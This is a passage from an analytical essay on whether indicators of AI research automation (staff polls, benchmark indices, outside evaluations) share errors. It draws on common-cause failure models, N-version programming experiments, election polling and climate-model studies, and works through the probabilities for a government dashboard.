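The result depends heavily on the final step, which has to multiply the labour speedup by another 1.6 to raise it from 6.3 to 10. Without this step, the staff figure would be about twice the derived one. Redwood Research's formula has no such step and implies that a true twelvefold speedup would make progress almost three times as fast.

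Other estimates of the labour speedup needed to double progress are quite different. Redwood's formula gives about 5.3, and Anthropic's estimate in the spring was about 40. A speedup of 12 would be far more than enough by Redwood's formula and far too little by Anthropic's estimate. The staff figure matches the benchmark trend under Cotra's conversion, but nobody knows which conversion is right.

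### How independent the ten and the twelve are

The twelvefold figure comes from Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji reactions. Brinsa reports that in October staff said, on average, that the most capable internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. EconoTimes describes 12 as the high end of the estimates, which would make the match with 10 less close. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much deliberation. Emoji reactions are also normally visible to colleagues, so later voters can see earlier votes.

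The two figures have some separate sources of error. If staff misremember how long work took before AI, that raises the 12 but has no direct effect on AECI. If the benchmark trend is too steep because Anthropic has tuned its models to the tests, that raises the 10 but may not change staff experience.

But both concern Anthropic's internal models, and both reached the public through METR's report after Anthropic had decided what to redact. METR's judgement that progress had doubled, which was Cotra's starting point, drew partly on interviews with the staff who use those models. If enthusiasm among Anthropic's researchers made METR more willing to settle on a doubling, it could have affected both the 10 and the 12.

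Cotra also knew the poll result when writing the essay. The step from 4–9 to 10 is the loosest part of the calculation, and knowing the result can influence such a judgement even when the author is careful. An estimate made before Cotra saw the poll would have been a stronger test.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. Cotra's 10 means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and typing. Staff who say that they are 12 times as fast may mean that last week's tasks would have taken 12 times as long without AI. As METR's survey showed, answers about speed can be much higher than answers about value, because people use AI for work that they would otherwise have skipped. If staff also overestimate their speed by the factor of 1.5 found in METR's 2025 trial, the 12 falls to 8, which is still within Cotra's range of 4 to 9, so a substantial error in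 the poll would not have stopped the two figures from matching.

Even if the two figures were fully independent, their closeness would be only weak evidence that staff report accurately. If each figure is typically off by a factor of 2, with unrelated errors, and both methods are right on average, the figures would be within 20 percent of each other only about 15 percent of the time. If staff typically reported twice the true speedup, the figures would be that close about 11.5 percent of the time. The match is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if staff are accurate as it is if they exaggerate twofold.

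## How a set of indicators can fail together

People put several indicators on a dashboard partly so that if one fails to show that a threshold has been crossed, another will. Engineers use backup parts for the same reason, and have long known that a backup can fail at the same time as the part it backs up. An aircraft once crashed because a single mode of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system. Engineers' methods for estimating this risk also work for a dashboard.

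### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) defines a common-cause event as one in which two or more components are in a failed state at about the same time because of a shared cause. It excludes cascades, in which one component's failure causes the next to fail, because analysts model those separately. A dashboard of indicators can have both kinds of failure. If benchmark scores are wrong, the error can cascade into a rate of progress calculated from them. If a company leaves its best unreleased model out of all its published figures, that omission is a common cause that makes every indicator that depends on those figures too low.

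The simplest way to put a number on common-cause failure is the beta factor:

β = chance that a component fails from the shared cause / total chance that it fails

The model assumes that the shared cause disables every component in the group. Suppose each of two pumps fails 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.01 percent of the time. With a β of 5 percent, both fail about 0.06 percent of the time, six times as often, and most of those double failures come from the shared cause.

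Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, note that engineering standards still use the beta factor by default. Its value is typically 1 to 10 percent, and higher when components share an environment, design or maintenance. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses a checklist by Humphreys that grades a system on eight features and converts the grades into a beta factor. The worst grade on every feature gives 30 percent, and the best grade on every feature gives 0.1 percent.

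These values may be too low for a dashboard, because they come from a field where many failures are due to physical wear. Parts tend to wear out at different times, so a spare helps a great deal. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, points out that redundancy doesn't automatically bring the same benefit in software, where failures come from design mistakes. Indicators are more like software, since their errors come mostly from how people designed the tests and questions.

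### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known evidence on shared design mistakes comes from research on N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently and each fails once in a thousand runs, a given pair will fail together once in a million runs.

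*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a single set might have removed the same faults from every program.

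They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs.

To find out how many joint failures to expect by chance, let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the programs' individual failure rates. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

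*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

The chance that exactly one fails, *P*₁, is the sum of 27 similar products, one for each program failing while the rest succeed. The expected number of inputs on which two or more fail is 1,000,000 × (1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁), or about 126. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

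Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the comparison had limited precision. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so having the same teachers can't be the main explanation.

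One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Another is that testing tends to catch unusual mistakes and miss common ones. If the same is true of indicators, careful checking could raise β. A company would find its faulty timers and miscounted lines but miss the mistakes that its testers and staff all make. The indicators would be more accurate, but a larger fraction of their remaining error would be shared.

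### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said the experiment had examined only casual programming by students, on a small problem and with too little testing. They also said a more disciplined UCLA experiment had produced a different result. Its team removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and found only one fault that two programs shared.

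Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, lower than any published rate from the UCLA experiments (though at least one of those experiments may have used unusually hard inputs). They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not reported whether its programs failed together more often than chance would predict. A NASA-led group that included Kelly had tested this on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

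This account comes from one side of the argument, but its point about identical faults is sound, and the NASA result is hard to explain away. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than their critics suggested. They didn't conclude that N-version programming was useless, only that independence had failed for one particular problem, so reliability estimates that assumed it might be too optimistic.

Joseph also objected that a majority of the programs gives a wrong answer only if their errors are similar. If two of three programs fail in different ways, the computer can at least detect that they disagree. This objection matters less for a dashboard of yes-or-no indicators. Such an indicator can miss a crossed threshold only by not triggering, so misses with different causes look the same.

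Programs written by AI models have since shown the same pattern as the students' programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many had used the wrong circle in a geometry problem, the one that passes through three points instead of the smallest one that contains them.

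Using programs from different agent systems gave little protection against shared failures. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different systems and each had failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Similarly, if a government adds a second AI company's figures to its dashboard, they may be less independent of the first company's figures than it expects.

### Four indicators and one crossed threshold

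Suppose that a government watches one indicator from each of the four families, and that each indicator either signals that a company has crossed a threshold or stays quiet. If the company has crossed it, each indicator has a 30 percent chance of missing this. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss is

0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or 0.8 percent

Now suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from one shared failure, such as the company leaving its best model out of every figure. That is a β of two-thirds. The other 10 points come from private failures, which only make a difference in the 80 percent of cases without the shared failure. In those cases, each indicator therefore misses with probability 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. The chance that all four miss is now

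0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴ = 0.2002, or 20 percent

The chance that all the indicators miss at once is now 25 times as high, although each indicator is as reliable as before. Someone who checked them one at a time would find a 30 percent miss rate for each and see no difference between the two dashboards.

The government might wait for two signals, to avoid acting on a single false alarm. It then gets no warning if three or four indicators miss:

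independent: 0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.084, or 8 percent

shared failure: 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.125⁴ + 4 × 0.125³ × 0.875) = 0.206, or 21 percent

The 4 appears because any one of the four indicators could be the one that signals.

### How reassuring silence should be

False reassurance occurs when indicators with a shared error are all quiet and people therefore believe that a company has not crossed a threshold. To see how large the mistake can be, suppose the government starts with a 20 percent probability that the company has crossed the threshold. If the company hasn't crossed it, each of four indicators has a 90 percent chance of staying quiet, and false alarms are independent. In that case, all four are quiet with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656.

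By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a crossing after four quiet indicators is

(0.2 × *M*) / (0.2 × *M* + 0.8 × 0.656)

where *M* is the chance that all four miss a crossing. For independent misses,

(0.2 × 0.0081) / (0.2 × 0.0081 + 0.8 × 0.656) = 0.0016 / 0.5265 = 0.003, or 0.3 percent

With the shared failure,

(0.2 × 0.2002) / (0.2 × 0.2002 + 0.8 × 0.656) = 0.0400 / 0.5649 = 0.071, or 7 percent

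A government that wrongly assumed the indicators were independent would estimate the risk at about 1 in 325 when it was really 1 in 14. If its initial estimate had been 50 percent, its final estimate would be 1.2 percent instead of 23 percent.

A single quiet indicator would have lowered the probability from 20 to 7.7 percent, so the other three add almost nothing. The next table varies the 20 points while keeping each indicator's total chance of missing at 30 percent.

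| Points from the shared failure | β | All four miss | Fewer than two signal | Probability of a crossing after four quiet indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 3.6% | 9.6% | 1.3% |
| 9 | 30% | 9.3% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| 15 | 50% | 15.1% | 16.6% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 67% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 7.1% |
| 25 | 83% | 25.0% | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 100% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 10.3% |

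When every indicator is silent, even a β of 10 percent, the top of the usual engineering range, makes a miss more than four times as likely as it would be if the indicators were independent. The two-signal rule is less sensitive to a small β because misses private to individual indicators already make it fail fairly often.

In the last two rows, four quiet indicators are slightly less reassuring than one. If the company hasn't crossed the threshold, four working indicators will give at least one false alarm 34 percent of the time, so silence from all four is weak evidence that something has suppressed them all.

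Even a small chance that its indicators share a failure should affect a government's estimate. If it sees a 10 percent chance of the 20-point shared failure and a 90 percent chance that the misses are independent, then *M* is 0.9 × 0.0081 + 0.1 × 0.2002, or 0.027. After four quiet indicators, its probability should then be about 1 percent, three times the figure under independence.

The beta factor can also overstate the risk of shared failure. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since warned that uncertainties in common-cause modelling can lead analysts to overestimate it. One reason to expect this on a dashboard is that the model assumes a shared fault disables all four indicators at once, whereas a real fault might leave one working.

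The binomial failure rate model allows for partial failures of this kind. Suppose that a shared fault occurs 25 percent of the time and makes each indicator miss with probability 0.8, so that it still accounts for 20 of the 30 points. In the other 75 percent of cases, each indicator misses with probability 0.10 / 0.75, or 0.133. The chance that all four miss is then

0.25 × 0.8⁴ + 0.75 × 0.133⁴ = 0.103, or 10 percent

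This is half the earlier figure, and four quiet indicators now lower the probability of a crossing to 3.8 percent. But the two-signal rule still gives no warning 21 percent of the time, because the shared fault often leaves only one indicator working.

### Shared false alarms

The nuclear definition of failure includes a component operating when it shouldn't, which on a dashboard would be a false alarm. An error that inflates all the indicators, such as the effect of training models on the kinds of task that testers prefer, could set off every signal even though the company had not crossed the threshold.

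In the example, each of the four indicators gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time. If the false alarms are independent, all four occur together with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 cases. If 6 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared upward error, all four occur together 6 percent of the time.

Four signals then mean much less. Under full independence, the chance of four signals is 0.7⁴, or 0.24, if the company has crossed the threshold and 0.0001 if it hasn't. Four signals would therefore raise the government's probability from 20 percent to 99.8 percent. Now suppose that the dashboard has both the shared upward error and the 20-point shared failure to detect a crossing. The chance of four signals is 0.8 × 0.875⁴, or 0.47, after a crossing and 0.06 without one. The probability becomes

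(0.2 × 0.47) / (0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.06) = 0.66, or 66 percent

One signal alone would have raised it to 64 percent.

Three signals and one quiet indicator would be much stronger evidence than four signals, raising the probability above 99 percent, because the model assumes that the shared error sets off every indicator, so a quiet one rules that error out. Real errors don't always set off every indicator, so nobody should be that confident in practice. Still, when three indicators signal and a fourth that depends on the same source does not, that is some evidence that something other than a shared error caused the signals.

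The government can choose how many signals to require. The table compares the possible rules for a dashboard with independent errors and for one with both shared failures. For comparison, a single indicator misses 30 percent of crossings and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time.

| Signals required | No warning after a crossing: independent | No warning after a crossing: shared | False warning: independent | False warning: shared |
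|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 20.0% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| Two | 8.4% | 20.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| Three | 34.8% | 26.3% | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| Four | 76.0% | 53.1% | 0.01% | 6.0% |

If the indicators' errors are independent, the government can make either kind of mistake very rare by accepting more of the other. Shared failures set a minimum for both, so no rule in the table brings missed crossings below 20 percent or false warnings below 6 percent. A government that raised its requirement from two signals to four would miss far more crossings and avoid hardly any false warnings.

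Dependence can sometimes help. If one signal is enough to trigger a warning, shared errors make false warnings less common because the false alarms tend to occur together instead of on separate occasions.

### When several dependent indicators still beat one

With both shared failures, the two-signal rule misses 21 percent of crossings and gives false warnings 7 percent of the time, both lower than the rates for one indicator. The rule does better because a private error in one indicator can't decide the outcome when the other three are working.

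Redundant software shows a similar pattern. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) used the 1986 data to calculate how often a majority vote among three programs would fail. On average, the trios failed about 19 times less often than a single program. This was a large improvement, but the programs' individual failure rates imply that the trios would have failed more than 600 times less often if the failures had been independent.

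In the NASA data, voting reduced failures by a factor of between 2 and 64 across six test conditions, and by a factor of less than 5 in four of them. The reduction was smallest in the condition where single programs were most reliable. The software researcher Les Hatton had argued that better programs would gain more from voting, but Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the gain could rise or fall as programs improved. Better indicators may therefore be no less dependent than worse ones.

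Ron and colleagues found that combining AI-written programs in trios by vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and two better programs could usually outvote it. But voting couldn't help where two or more programs in a trio had the same fault, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

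In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompts. This suggests that varying the sources of a dashboard's indicators will help more than varying their form.

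Suppose that the government replaces one of the four indicators with one that has the same error rates but is fully independent of the company. The chance that all four miss a crossing falls from 20 percent to

0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³) = 0.060, or 6 percent

Four quiet indicators then lower the probability of a crossing to 2.3 percent instead of 7.1.

But the two-signal rule would still miss 21 percent of crossings. When the shared failure stops the three company indicators from signaling, the outside indicator can provide only one signal. To benefit from it, the government would have to change the rule, for example by acting on either the outside indicator alone or any two of the company's three. It would then miss 7 percent of crossings, but false warnings would rise from 7 to 16 percent. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a crossing than to act on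 a false warning.

All these results depend on the size of the shared failure, which a government can't learn from experience in time because its dashboard would first have to miss several crossings. Software engineers have a similar problem with very reliable systems, because these almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for such systems, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

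## Testing how dependent the indicators are

The value of a dashboard depends heavily on how closely two indicators' errors move together at a given true level of automation (the error correlation). A government can't determine this from a chart of the indicators, because indicators that track real progress will rise together even if they share no errors.

### Why two rising indicators prove little

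Subtracting the upward trend from each indicator and correlating the remainders would give the error correlation if progress were perfectly steady. But some models really are better than the trend, and they push both indicators up. If this real unevenness has the same variance as each indicator's error, the remainders will have a correlation of 0.5 even if the errors are unrelated. An error correlation of 0.5 with perfectly steady progress would give the same result. A company also releases too few models to measure the correlation well. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.5 would run from about −0.3 to 0.9.

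The apparent acceleration of 2024 is a real example of this problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and calls this consistent with a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. The two curves would look much the same whether these models made general progress faster or their training suited the kinds of task in both measures.

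An analyst needs to know the true values to calculate errors directly. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues point out in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018) that these are usually unknown, because people run surveys to find out what they don't already know.

### Paired measurement and the o3 scores

One way to manage without the truth is for a company and an outsider to measure the same thing. Subtracting one reading from the other gives

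company's reading − outsider's reading = company's own error − outsider's own error

Subtracting one indicator from another that measures the same quantity cancels both the true value and any error they share. A gap therefore shows that at least one indicator has an error of its own, but not which one. If there is no gap, the two could still share an error of any size.

The best-known pair of results is for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25 percent of them. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April 2025, and that o3 did worse than OpenAI had stated.

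OpenAI's announcements contained part of the explanation. Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer noted that the announcements for o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10 percent or less and one of at least 25 percent. Epoch AI measured 11 percent for o3-mini. Glazer didn't know what the higher scores represented, but suggested that OpenAI might have used extreme amounts of computing power, extra tools or a majority vote among many answers.

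Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives similar reasons and adds that the two organisations may have used different problems, with 180 in OpenAI's set and 290 in Epoch AI's. Scores on random sets of those sizes would rarely differ by more than about 7 points by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 points or more, but one set may have been harder. OpenAI and Epoch AI could have distinguished between these explanations by each running its own set-up on both sets of problems.

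The outside evaluator's score can also be the wrong one. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath because they were increasingly running out. In Epoch AI's July 2025 test of xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest tier, the model scored 2 percent, but technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked such cases as wrong. Correct answers to all eight would have raised the score to 19 percent. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes a similar correction on that coding benchmark, where many models' scores jumped after Epoch AI improved its set-up, although the models hadn't changed.

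The two FrontierMath measurements were also not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI has the solutions to all but 50 of them, which Epoch AI held back for independent tests.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the update raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. No comparison between two laboratories would have exposed this common-mode error if both had used the faulty problems.

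Contamination is as hard to detect with a pair of measurements as with one, because both measurements test the same model. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports evidence that every model it checked had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. An outsider who reran the benchmark perfectly would have gotten the same inflated scores.

### Pairs from 2026

Larger collections of pairs now exist. *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a project of the research fellowship SPAR, compared developers' benchmark scores with independent scores for the same models in 194 cases. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

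Some of that gap may come from differences in setup. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that an AI model helped decide which scores were comparable and might have introduced its own bias. Only 15 of the 291 benchmarks had enough scores from both sides to cross-check.

The gap also seems to depend on the benchmark. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own for eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found no significant difference for any of them. The seven scores reported by developers were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a margin of error of about 2 points if the errors were unrelated. A typical gap of 5 points on that benchmark is therefore unlikely. But in an earlier case, Anthropic reported 65 percent for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55 percent over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings.

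Readers can subtract an average gap of 5 points. For a dashboard, it matters more whether a company that scores itself too high on one test also does so on others. Donahue's confidence interval implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, if the cases are independent. If the companies' true average gaps had a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between one company's gaps on two benchmarks would be 5²/11², or about 0.2. Donahue's figures for each developer are a starting point for estimating the real correlation, though the estimate would miss errors that outsiders share.

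Some pairs of indicators that appear independent share a source. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* contrasted two readings of Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's AECI, the model represented about six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index put it on the existing trend. But the outside estimates were conversions of Anthropic's own scores, not independent measurements. They could also contain an error from Anthropic's scale, which Anthropic had set using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

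Even a real measurement by Epoch AI wouldn't have been directly comparable with Anthropic's. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and overlaps too little with the public data.

Pairs of judgements can also be imperfectly matched. According to the website jc-aiwiki's summary of the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. METR's testing "agreed", but METR had judged whether the model could reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerned a doubling in the pace of progress. Both judgements could be right, or only one, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether their errors are related.

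### Campbell and Fiske's table

Psychologists have a method for finding out whether measurements agree because of what they measure or because of how people measured it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. They gave four tests for the results:

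1. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should have a substantial correlation.
2. That correlation should be higher than the one between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than the one between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever method people use.

Many of the measurements they examined failed. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children apparently rated classmates as generally good or bad. In another study, interviews gave a correlation of 0.64 between people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses. The interviews alone might have suggested a general attitude to authority, but a checklist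 didn't support one.

Like those interviews, a dashboard filled by one company contains several measurements from one source. A fuller table would treat each company's level of automation as a trait and each family of indicators as a method. The invented figures below are correlations between quarterly readings after an analyst has removed the common upward trend.

| | Company A: benchmarks | Company A: staff estimates | Company B: benchmarks |
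|---|---|---|---|
| Company A: staff estimates | 0.4 | | |
| Company B: benchmarks | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Company B: staff estimates | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

These indicators pass the second test, since 0.4 is higher than 0.1, but fail the third because the two companies' benchmark scores agree with each other more than company A's benchmark scores agree with its staff. The benchmark scores may agree because both companies train their models on similar test problems.

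The table can't show why company A's two indicators agree as well as they do. They may both reflect real automation there, or they may share an error that comes from the company. If an equally precise outside benchmark of company A's models had a correlation of only 0.2 with the staff estimates, about half of the original correlation of 0.4 would seem to come from links in the provenance chain that the company controls.

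The main obstacle is the small number of readings. With eight quarters of data, nobody could distinguish a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.5. A company could get more cases by comparing its research teams, with coding and experiment design as the traits, and staff estimates and activity logs as the methods. That might show whether enthusiastic teams rate everything highly, but it would not detect optimism that all the teams share.

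### Election polls, where the truth arrives

Once the true answer is known, an analyst can calculate each indicator's error, as pollsters can after an election. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. They used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, so that few voters would have changed their minds before voting. They then separated each poll's own error from the error it shared with other polls of the same election.

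The typical polling error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins of error implied. Those margins usually cover only chance differences in who is sampled. *Survey Statistics* (2026) points out that polls also miss some groups, fail to get answers from others and depend on imperfect models.

The shared error averaged about 2 points. Different polling organisations have trouble reaching the same people and make similar assumptions about who will vote. If the shared errors follow a bell curve, the published figures give a rough estimate of the error correlation:

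| Election | Typical error of one poll | Average size of shared error | Implied error correlation | Upper limit on effective number of polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 points | 2.1 points | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.3 points | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| President | 2.5 points | 1.2 points | 0.36 | 2.8 |

On these estimates, an unlimited number of polls of a Senate race is worth about two independent ones, even though competing firms conduct them.

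Averaged across all the elections, the polls were not biased towards either party. The shared error was large in many individual races but changed direction, so a fixed correction could not have removed it. Indicators of AI research automation could have the same problem if, for example, saturation holds them all down one year and training towards tests pushes them all up the next.

### Climate models that share code

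Climate scientists can compare their models with the observed climate. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, did this for 24 models and 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature. They mapped where each model was wrong and calculated how similar the maps were. One of their two measures was

effective number = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent pattern. If one pattern accounts for everything, the effective number is 1. If all 24 patterns matter equally, it is 24.

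Pennell and Reichler first removed the error pattern the models shared, and still found an effective number of only 7.5 to 9. An extra model would have added 1 to 1.5 percent more information, compared with 4.2 percent if the models had been independent. When they kept the shared pattern, the effective number fell to between 3 and 4. The lower figure is more relevant for judging the average of all the models, because averaging can't remove an error they share.

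Even that figure is too high by the standard used for dashboards. When every pair has the same correlation, *r*, the eigenvalue formula becomes *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*²), which gives 3.6 for 24 models and an *r* of 0.5. The formula for the accuracy of an average uses *r* instead of *r*² and gives 1.9. A published "effective number" should therefore come with the formula used to calculate it.

Shared code explained only part of the similarity. After the common pattern was removed, nine pairs of models had significantly related errors, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But removing six of these models raised the effective number of the remaining models by less than 10 percent. Other similarities, perhaps in resolution or in how scientists simplify physical processes, apparently mattered more.

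Other researchers have traced the relationships among climate models without calculating errors. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. In the resulting family tree, models from the same institution were close together, as were successive versions of the same model. Knutti and colleagues extended the work to a newer generation of models in 2013, in a paper also called *Climate model genealogy*. The new models matched observations better, but most were still closely tied to their predecessors.

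### What carries over to AI

A family tree is the easiest of these tools to apply to a dashboard, because analysts can draw one from provenance chains and from similarities between models' mistakes. But the climate results suggest that the tree would miss much of the dependence among the indicators.

The polling method is harder to apply to AI research automation, which has no equivalent of an election result to check the indicators against. Todd used Anthropic's scores to predict that METR would measure a time horizon of about six hours for Mythos Preview at an 80 percent success rate. A correct prediction would have shown that two sets of tests agreed, but it would not have shown that research had sped up.

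METR's 2025 trial is the closest equivalent so far to an election result. It exposed an error that developers and outside experts shared, but one outcome can't show how often such errors occur or how large they usually are.

An analyst would need roughly 54 outcomes to measure an error correlation of 0.5 to within 0.2. A company with one major release a quarter would take more than 13 years to supply them, and its benchmarks and survey questions would change many times in that period. Adding more companies would help less than proportionally. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polling errors in different races in the same state had correlations of 0.39 to 0.50, and AI companies' errors in the same quarter may be related for similar reasons.

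Until better evidence exists, a government can test whether its conclusion holds across a range of plausible correlations between the indicators' errors. Suppose the average reading of six equally precise indicators exceeds a threshold by the typical error of a single indicator, and the government had no earlier view of the true value. The chance that the true value is below the threshold is 0.7 percent if the errors are independent, 4 percent if their correlation is 0.2, and 10 percent if it is 0.5.

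## Evidence from outside the companies

Governments can't yet measure how strongly the companies' indicators share errors, but they can look for evidence from outside the companies. One independent indicator can be more informative than any number of additional indicators from the same company. Such evidence is scarce, even for a government with its own testers.

On 29 November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced AI models, wrote to the prime minister about AI systems that help build their successors. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's directors saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the institute relied on its own tests and internal data from the companies. The figures on automation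 include OpenAI's count of agent work (almost six eight-hour days for each day a researcher works), Anthropic's estimate that AI leads 26 percent of its research and development, and METR's finding that models were improving about twice as fast as before. All three depend on data from inside the companies.

How much an outside source helps depends on which links of the provenance chain it replaces.

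| Outside source | Links it replaces | Links that stay with the company | Main cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Task, running, scoring, publication | System measured | Computing power, and new tasks for new models | Months after the company's staff start using the model |
| Assessors inside a company | Scoring, and part of the question and publication | System, most of the data | Skilled staff, and dependence on the company for access | About three months in METR's case |
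| Audited accounts and filings | Part of the scoring and publication | System, underlying records | Small for a company that already has to file | Weeks for quarterly figures, longer for audited ones |
| Chips, electricity and hiring | Nearly all, but for a different quantity | Use of the chips and staff | Steady work by analysts | Days for prices, months for most other data |
| Disclosures by staff | Publication | Usually all the others | Risk to the person's career | Unpredictable |
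| Reports required by law | Publication, and the question if the law sets it | System, running, scoring | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Whatever the law sets |

### InnovationEval

In October 2026 Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether an AI agent can carry out a whole research project by itself. The agent must invent a training method as good as one people recently published that the model has never seen (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In this first version, the published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

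Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip). Each model's allotment would cost about $6,000 at $2 an hour, which Todd gives as the spring price of renting an H100 chip. The agents had no internet access and had to think of ideas, write the code, run and analyse the experiments, and keep trying until they succeeded or gave up. Epoch AI then compared their improvement over a strong existing method with SDPO's improvement over the same method.

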